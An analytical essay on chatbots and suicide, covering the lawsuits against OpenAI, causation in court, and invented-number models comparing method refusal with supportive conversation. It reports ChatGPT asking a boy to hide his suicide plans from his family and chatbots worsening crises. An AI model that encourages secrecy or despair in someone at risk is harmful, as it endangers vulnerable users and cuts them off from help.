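When very many users are in crisis, some would also die whatever the chatbot did. Sam Altman estimated in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. Simple arithmetic gives a similar number. About 14,000 people die by suicide worldwide each week, and if a tenth of them had used ChatGPT, that would be 1,400. *News Alert* presents Altman's estimate as an admission, but this arithmetic does not show how ChatGPT affected any of them.

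A set of lawsuits can reveal little about a chatbot's overall effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a million people talk to a chatbot about suicide in a year, and 1,000 of them would die by suicide that year if the chatbot did not exist.

| Invented chatbot | Deaths prevented | Deaths caused | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no effect | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Helps more than it harms | 300 | 100 | 800 |
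| Only harms | 0 | 100 | 1,100 |

The second chatbot reduces deaths by a fifth and the third raises them by a tenth. Yet in each case, 100 families could truthfully say that the chatbot caused their loss, and anyone who saw only those families' lawsuits could not tell which chatbot reduced deaths overall.

A shocking transcript doesn't by itself show that a chatbot caused a death. If the first chatbot gave one user in 50 an appalling reply, about 20 of the 1,000 people who died would have such a reply in their records, even though the replies had made no difference. The second chatbot's good average effect doesn't excuse the harm it does, because its developer could try to remove that harm and keep the benefit.

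Techdirt argues that no evidence shows that the hopelessness of people who died would have disappeared without the chatbot. That is true of most cases, but it doesn't mean that the chatbot made no difference, and Techdirt accepts that some replies could make a crisis worse. A detailed record can also make coincidence a poor explanation, for example if it shows that someone gave up a plan and returned to it minutes after a chatbot's reply, or used details that they could have learned only from the chatbot.

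Cases are also better evidence of how chatbots behave than of what caused the deaths. If a transcript shows ChatGPT asking a boy to hide his plans from his family, then ChatGPT could produce that reply, and OpenAI needs to prevent it whether or not it affected what happened to him.

### Encouragement as a cause in court

Courts have to decide individual cases despite this uncertainty. In Commonwealth v. Carter, the case of the young woman who told her boyfriend to resume an attempt, a Massachusetts court treated encouragement as the cause of his suicide. Massachusetts had no specific law against encouraging suicide, so prosecutors charged her with involuntary manslaughter and had to prove that her conduct caused his death.

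For weeks she had sent him messages urging him on and discussing how he might do it. The trial judge found those messages reckless but did not find that they caused his death, because he had since broken off the attempt on his own. The judge held her responsible for telling him to resume it and then doing nothing to get him help. He already had the method information he needed, so she could not have caused his death by supplying it. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019.

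The ruling doesn't apply directly to chatbots. The judge could consider what Carter knew and intended, while the lawsuits against OpenAI mostly concern how a company designed a product. Few chatbot cases are likely to have such a clear turning point. In other respects, the families have an easier task. The main evidence of what Carter said on the phone was a message she later sent to a friend, whereas a chatbot's log preserves every word. Prosecutors also had to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, while the families, in a civil case, have to show only that ChatGPT was more likely than not a substantial factor in the death. California law doesn't require it to be the only factor.

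### The lawsuits in December 2026

Raine v. OpenAI is now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. The court brought together 12 cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen by late July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. On 1 December, Focal News put the number at 33. Not all of the cases concern deaths. Two of the plaintiffs who sued in October and expect to join the proceeding say that ChatGPT drew them into psychosis, from which they are now recovering.

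The parties in the proceeding before Judge Ethan Schulman disagree over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability. The families say it is a product, and that choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are defects. The federal lawsuit over Soelberg's suicide is going ahead separately, after a judge decided in April that the state cases might not resolve all its issues.

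Swift expects the litigation to last for years, and some cases may never produce a finding about cause. Techdirt notes that AI companies have settled many lawsuits over suicides because they do not want the publicity of a trial.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states' main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about its products' safety. A state could win on that charge without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

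## How can the effects of refusal and of conversation be compared?

Lawsuits can't show whether a chatbot prevents more deaths by withholding method information or by how it treats people in the rest of the conversation. Arithmetic can't settle this either, but it can show which facts the answer depends on. Spittal, Pirkis and colleagues (2012), in *Declines in the Lethality of Suicide Attempts*, start from the fact that the number of suicides equals the number of attempts, fatal or not, multiplied by the probability that an attempt ends in death. Dividing the attempts by method gives a formula with a place for both refusal and conversation:

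Deaths = N × a × the sum over all methods of (share × case fatality)

Here N is the number of people at risk and a is each person's chance of making an attempt in a given period, such as a year. A method's share is the fraction of attempts made with it. Refusal mainly changes the shares, because some people who can't learn about one method will use another. The rest of the conversation mainly changes a.

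Australia is an example of why it helps to keep these parts separate. Hospital admissions for suicide attempts there rose from 16,797 in 1994 to 32,304 in 2007, while suicides fell from 2,287 to 1,787. Anyone looking only at deaths might have concluded that fewer people were attempting suicide. The share of recorded attempts that ended in death fell from 12% to 5%. About half of the fall in suicides after 1997 was in deaths by one method, which product standards had made less dangerous.

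### A worked example

Suppose that 100,000 people at risk talk to a chatbot over a year and that 2% of them attempt suicide. A fifth of those who make an attempt use method A, and half of them die. The rest use method B, and 5% of them die. These numbers and the effects in the table are all invented.

| Scenario | Attempts with A | Attempts with B | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 1,600 | 280 |
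| Refusal moves a tenth of A's users to B | 360 | 1,640 | 262 |
| Conversation cuts all attempts by a tenth | 360 | 1,440 | 252 |
| Both | 324 | 1,476 | 236 |
| Refusal moves a tenth of A's users to B, but alienates people and raises attempts by 6.9% | 385 | 1,753 | 280 |

Conversation prevents more deaths in this example only because it is assumed to change what five times as many people do, so the result doesn't show that conversation matters more. A tenth of all attempts is 200, while a tenth of A's users is 40 people. Each person who moves from A to B reduces the expected number of deaths by 0.45, about three times as much as preventing an average attempt does (0.14). Conversation would have to prevent 6.4% of attempts to match the refusal.

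A chatbot can decline to give details and still keep talking. The two aims conflict only in the last row, where the refusal itself leads some people to make an attempt. The 6.9% rise is 137 extra attempts, or one for every 730 people at risk. No study of chatbots so far could have detected an effect that small.

### Changing the assumptions

If half of the 40 people found the information somewhere else, refusal would prevent nine deaths instead of 18, and a rise in attempts of only 3.3% would cancel the benefit. The other source could be another chatbot. One user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed had moved from ChatGPT to Gemini after refusals on other subjects.

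Refusal could also save lives without changing which method people use. If people still used method A but knew less about it, and its case fatality fell from 50% to 45%, there would be 260 deaths. Refusal may be more likely to work this way than by changing the method when someone already has one in mind and asks only for details.

Some people might make no attempt if they could not use A. In the example, this makes little difference to the number of deaths because B is much less dangerous than A. If none of the 40 made an attempt, there would be 260 deaths instead of 262. But if B killed 40% of the people who used it, refusal would prevent only four deaths if all 40 switched to B, and 20 if none of them made an attempt. If B were more dangerous than A, refusal would increase deaths unless enough people made no attempt.

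Knipe and colleagues point out that the effect of switching also depends on how strongly the person intends to die, which the formula leaves out. In the formula, the 40 people who switch have the same 5% risk as everyone else who uses B. People determined enough to research a method may have a higher risk. If a fifth of the 40 died, there would be 268 deaths in total, and refusal would have prevented 12.

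A disclosure can also save someone after an attempt has begun, if it leads another person to reach them in time. Suppose half of the people who make an attempt have told the chatbot about their thoughts, and that disclosing prevents a tenth of the deaths among them. Deaths would fall by 5%, from 280 to 266. Adding refusal would reduce them to 249, or to 255 if curt refusals halved the number of people who disclosed. One therapist told Tang and colleagues that when she has to act on a client's suicidal intent, the client may decide to tell her nothing more. She can try to repair that relationship, but she doubted that a chatbot could.

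The best evidence on reaching people after a disclosure comes from a trial of a wellness chatbot called Sona, reported in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026). Clinicians tried to contact users whose questionnaire answers or messages suggested suicidal thoughts. Their first attempt came about 11 minutes after an alert, on average, but they reached only 31% of these users in the first phase and 42% in the second, when they could also send text messages. Few of the people they reached were in immediate danger, so the figures may not apply to people who are. Still, they suggest that even professionals who respond quickly will often fail to reach the user.

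A person whom refusal saves this year may still die by suicide later. *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions* (Ryen and Vimefall, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which 2.8% of people who had survived an attempt died by suicide within a year and 7.4% within ten years. At that rate, one or two of the 18 people whom refusal saved in the example would die by suicide within ten years. Later deaths would therefore reduce the benefit only slightly, unless these 18 people were much more determined to die than most survivors.

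The share of attempts that involve A makes a larger difference. *Forecasting the impact of means restriction on the suicide mortality rate* models restrictions only in countries where the method accounts for at least 20% of suicides among men or women, because restricting a rare method can do little to reduce total suicides. If only 2% of attempts in the example involved A, refusal would prevent about two of the 118 deaths.

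That seems to contradict the argument that withholding information matters most for unfamiliar methods, but the formula covers only a single year, and an unfamiliar method can become common within a few years, as one did in East Asia. *Dynamic Simulation Models of Suicide and Suicide-Related Behaviors* reviews 22 studies that simulate how suicidal behaviour changes over time, including the role of social influence. Such a simulation could represent a method spreading, but it would need even more numbers that nobody has measured.

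### Which quantities have real estimates?

| Quantity | Existing evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk (N) | OpenAI's weekly estimate for ChatGPT | How many different people this is over a year |
| Chance of an attempt (a) | Surveys and hospital records for whole populations | Any figure for people who talk to chatbots about suicide |
| Deaths by each method | National death records | Little, in countries with good records |
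| Attempts by each method, and case fatality | Hospital and death records | Attempts that never reach a hospital |
| Switching between methods | Studies of physical restrictions | Any study of people who were refused information |
| Effect of a refusal on the method used | None | Everything |
| Effect of a chatbot's conversation on attempts | None | Everything |

Even N depends heavily on who counts as being at risk. OpenAI counts people who show explicit signs of planning or intent, about 0.15% of weekly users. In the first phase of the Sona trial, 13% of participants reported some recent thoughts that they would be better off dead or of hurting themselves. Clinicians then questioned 22 of them. Seven reported recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt, and none was thinking of killing themselves at the time.

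Deaths are the easiest part to count. Yip, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing the change of suicide rates in the United States 2001–2023*, could divide the 49,014 US suicides in 2023 by age, sex, ethnicity and method. Attempts are much harder to count. The Australian figures leave out people who weren't admitted to hospital and include some who harmed themselves without wanting to die. Two of the economic studies reviewed by Ryen and Vimefall used a fatality rate of one in 13 or one in 15 attempts, while the estimate of 20 to 40 attempts for every death implies a lower rate. The 14% in the worked example is higher than any of these.

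Economists disagree about how many people switch to another method, even when the restriction is physical. One study estimating the value of a barrier on the Golden Gate Bridge assumed that everyone the barrier stopped would attempt suicide by another method. An Australian study of barriers assumed that nobody would, and a study of pesticide bans in 14 countries assumed that a few people would.

Some records do suggest a rough upper limit on the share of deaths that refusal could prevent. Bojanić, Turnbull and colleagues (2024), in *Suicide-related internet use among mental health patients who died by suicide*, asked British clinicians about patients who had died between 2011 and 2021. The clinicians knew whether 9,875 of the patients had used the internet in connection with suicide, and 523 of these (5.3%) had looked for method information. In the worked example, refusal prevents 6.4% of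 deaths, which is more than the 5.3% it would have prevented among these patients if withholding information had saved all 523 people.

The true share who searched was probably higher, since patients don't tell clinicians everything, and clinicians could not say whether 43% of the patients who died had searched. Rodway and colleagues put the share at 13% among young people. Chatbots may also have made such questions more common. Even so, the example probably overstates how much refusal helps.

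This comparison may also overstate the effect of conversation. In some trials, human help after a suicide attempt reduced further attempts by more than a tenth, but the helpers were mostly professionals who stayed in contact for weeks or months.

### Reasons to refuse even if the effect is small

Refusal can be right even if it prevents very few deaths, partly because providing the information would be complicity. If a shop assistant believes that a customer intends to kill himself, it is wrong to sell him the means, even if the shop next door will. Similarly, a company that lets its chatbot give a suicidal man the details he asks for helps him towards his death, even if he could have found them elsewhere. The formula leaves out complicity because it includes only outcomes.

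But a company can also be complicit through what its chatbot says in the rest of the conversation. If the chatbot tells the man that his family would be better off without him, the company contributes to his death. And if the chatbot refuses his request and then offers no further help, the company has put avoiding blame ahead of helping him.

A psychologist in Tang and colleagues' study made a related argument that it is best for a chatbot to refer the person to a professional, because her profession's first principle is to do no harm and nobody knows how a user will interpret what a chatbot writes. She recognised that the person might feel the chatbot was giving up on them, but thought any other reply could have the same effect. Her argument supports withholding details, which the person doesn't need, more strongly than it supports ending the conversation.

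Refusing technical details also does so little harm that even a small chance of saving a life justifies it. A novelist can write the scene without them. Refusal does more harm when a chatbot withholds general facts from a parent or a bereaved sister, and more still when it turns away someone who has asked for nothing. One user in Tang and colleagues' study came to accept a refusal as a safety measure, but "still felt like nobody could help me".

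Another advantage of refusal is that it doesn't require the model to judge the person correctly. A model may mistake a man in crisis for a novelist, especially if he is trying to pass as one. OpenAI says that when its filters miss content they should have blocked, it is usually because the software underestimated how serious the content was. If a chatbot withholds the most dangerous details from everyone, such a mistake does less harm. The change in Britain's gas supply likewise didn't depend on identifying who was at risk.

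A company can also check refusals fairly easily by putting the same question to a model a thousand times and counting the replies that contain a particular detail. Checking whether a conversation was good is much harder because experts disagree about what good means.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists' agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 depending on the quality they were rating, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they differed in their priorities: one approach put safety first, another put keeping the patient engaged first, and a third gave more weight to the patient's culture. A company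 that trained a model on their average rating might get replies that none of them would have chosen.

Agreement seems to be better when the criteria are more specific. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians sorted chatbots' behaviour into categories such as best practice or high potential for harm. A language model did the same, and its agreement with the clinicians was 0.76, about as good as their agreement with each other. This shows that people can apply a detailed standard consistently, but not that the standard is right. The language model gave its worst rating about 98 times, and only two of those ratings were for sharing information about suicide methods. A company that checked only for method information would have missed nearly all the behaviour that the language model rated most harmful.

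Detailed standards can also produce alarming figures that are easy to misread. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 models against criteria written by clinicians. In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step the clinicians had asked for, such as naming a particular crisis service. In most of these conversations the model still offered the user some route to help, although news coverage described them as conversations without a referral.

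### How could researchers measure the effects?

No ethics committee would let researchers give method information to a random half of suicidal users, so a randomised trial can't directly measure the effect of withholding it. Researchers could randomise almost everything else about the reply. For example, they could withhold the information from every user who asked about a method, but give one group only a brief refusal with a crisis number, if an ethics committee considered that acceptable, and also ask the other group about their safety and who could be with them. They could then compare how many people in each group kept talking, called someone or later made an attempt, to see whether blunt refusals alienate people.

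A Dutch trial shows that this kind of research is possible. Each month, about 3,800 people take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the website of the country's suicide prevention helpline. About 70% of them have severe thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,222 people who had severe thoughts and said they were unlikely to make contact, and asked them what was holding them back. A random half then received a message about the obstacle they had chosen, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. The others received the website's general advice.

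At the end, 33.1% of those who had received the tailored message used a link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the others, so the message made no clear difference to link use. It did slightly increase how likely people said they were to call later. Many of them had thought their problems were not serious enough for the helpline.

In both groups, far more people used the link than the usual figures suggest. They may have been unusually willing, since they had volunteered and stayed to the end, and the last page offered only two buttons, one to leave and one for the helpline. Everyone had also been asked why they did not want to call, which chatbots rarely ask. The trial can't show whether this question helped, because both groups answered it. A new trial could test this by asking only half the participants.

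Clicks on a link are a poor measure of survival, but only a few companies have enough users at risk for a trial that counts attempts or deaths. With the numbers in the worked example, researchers would need about 73,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attempts from 2% to 1.8%. Detecting the matching fall in deaths would take about 530,000 in each group, and detecting the 6.9% rise in attempts that would cancel the benefit of refusal would take about 170,000.

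Those companies already change how their chatbots respond to people in crisis, sometimes within weeks. They could learn a lot from these changes by choosing at random which users receive a new version first and comparing them with users who are still waiting. Such a study would add few risks beyond those of an ordinary release, provided that outside experts could stop it if one group did worse.

The effects of refusal would have to be studied less directly. Researchers could compare trends before and after a company tightened its rules with trends in countries or products where the rules stayed the same. *Has information on suicide methods provided via the Internet negatively impacted suicide rates?* (Paul, Mergl and Hegerl, 2017) compared German deaths by newly emerging methods with the number of Google searches for them. National figures can't show whether the people who searched were the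 people who died, and a widely reported death could itself cause searches. Researchers could also follow the same people over time, as *The Impact of Suicidality-Related Internet Use* did with young and middle-aged internet users. But people who look for method information are usually already in more danger, so a higher rate of attempts among them would not show that the information caused the attempts.

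Any of these studies should follow people for longer than one conversation. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk usually builds up over days or weeks of chatbot use. A reply that calms someone tonight could still make them more dependent on the chatbot by next month, but researchers who stopped following them the next morning would count the reply as a success.

Protecting people's privacy makes it hard to follow them for that long. The Dutch researchers collected no names or internet addresses. This probably made people more willing to answer honestly, but it meant the researchers could not find out who called the helpline later. More than a third of the participants also left before the end. To count attempts and deaths, researchers would have to identify people and link their conversations to hospital and death records. Some people would refuse, perhaps including many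 of those at greatest risk, and others might stop telling the chatbot about their suicidal thoughts once they knew researchers could read the conversations.

Researchers also can't just watch when a participant is in danger. Glasner and colleagues did not withhold any safety procedures for the study, so they had no comparison group and can't say whether the clinicians' calls helped. They could still have compared two acceptable ways of reaching people, such as calling first or texting first. One participant answered neither calls nor messages at the start of the study. A month later, they ignored another call but replied to a text, and disclosed current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan.
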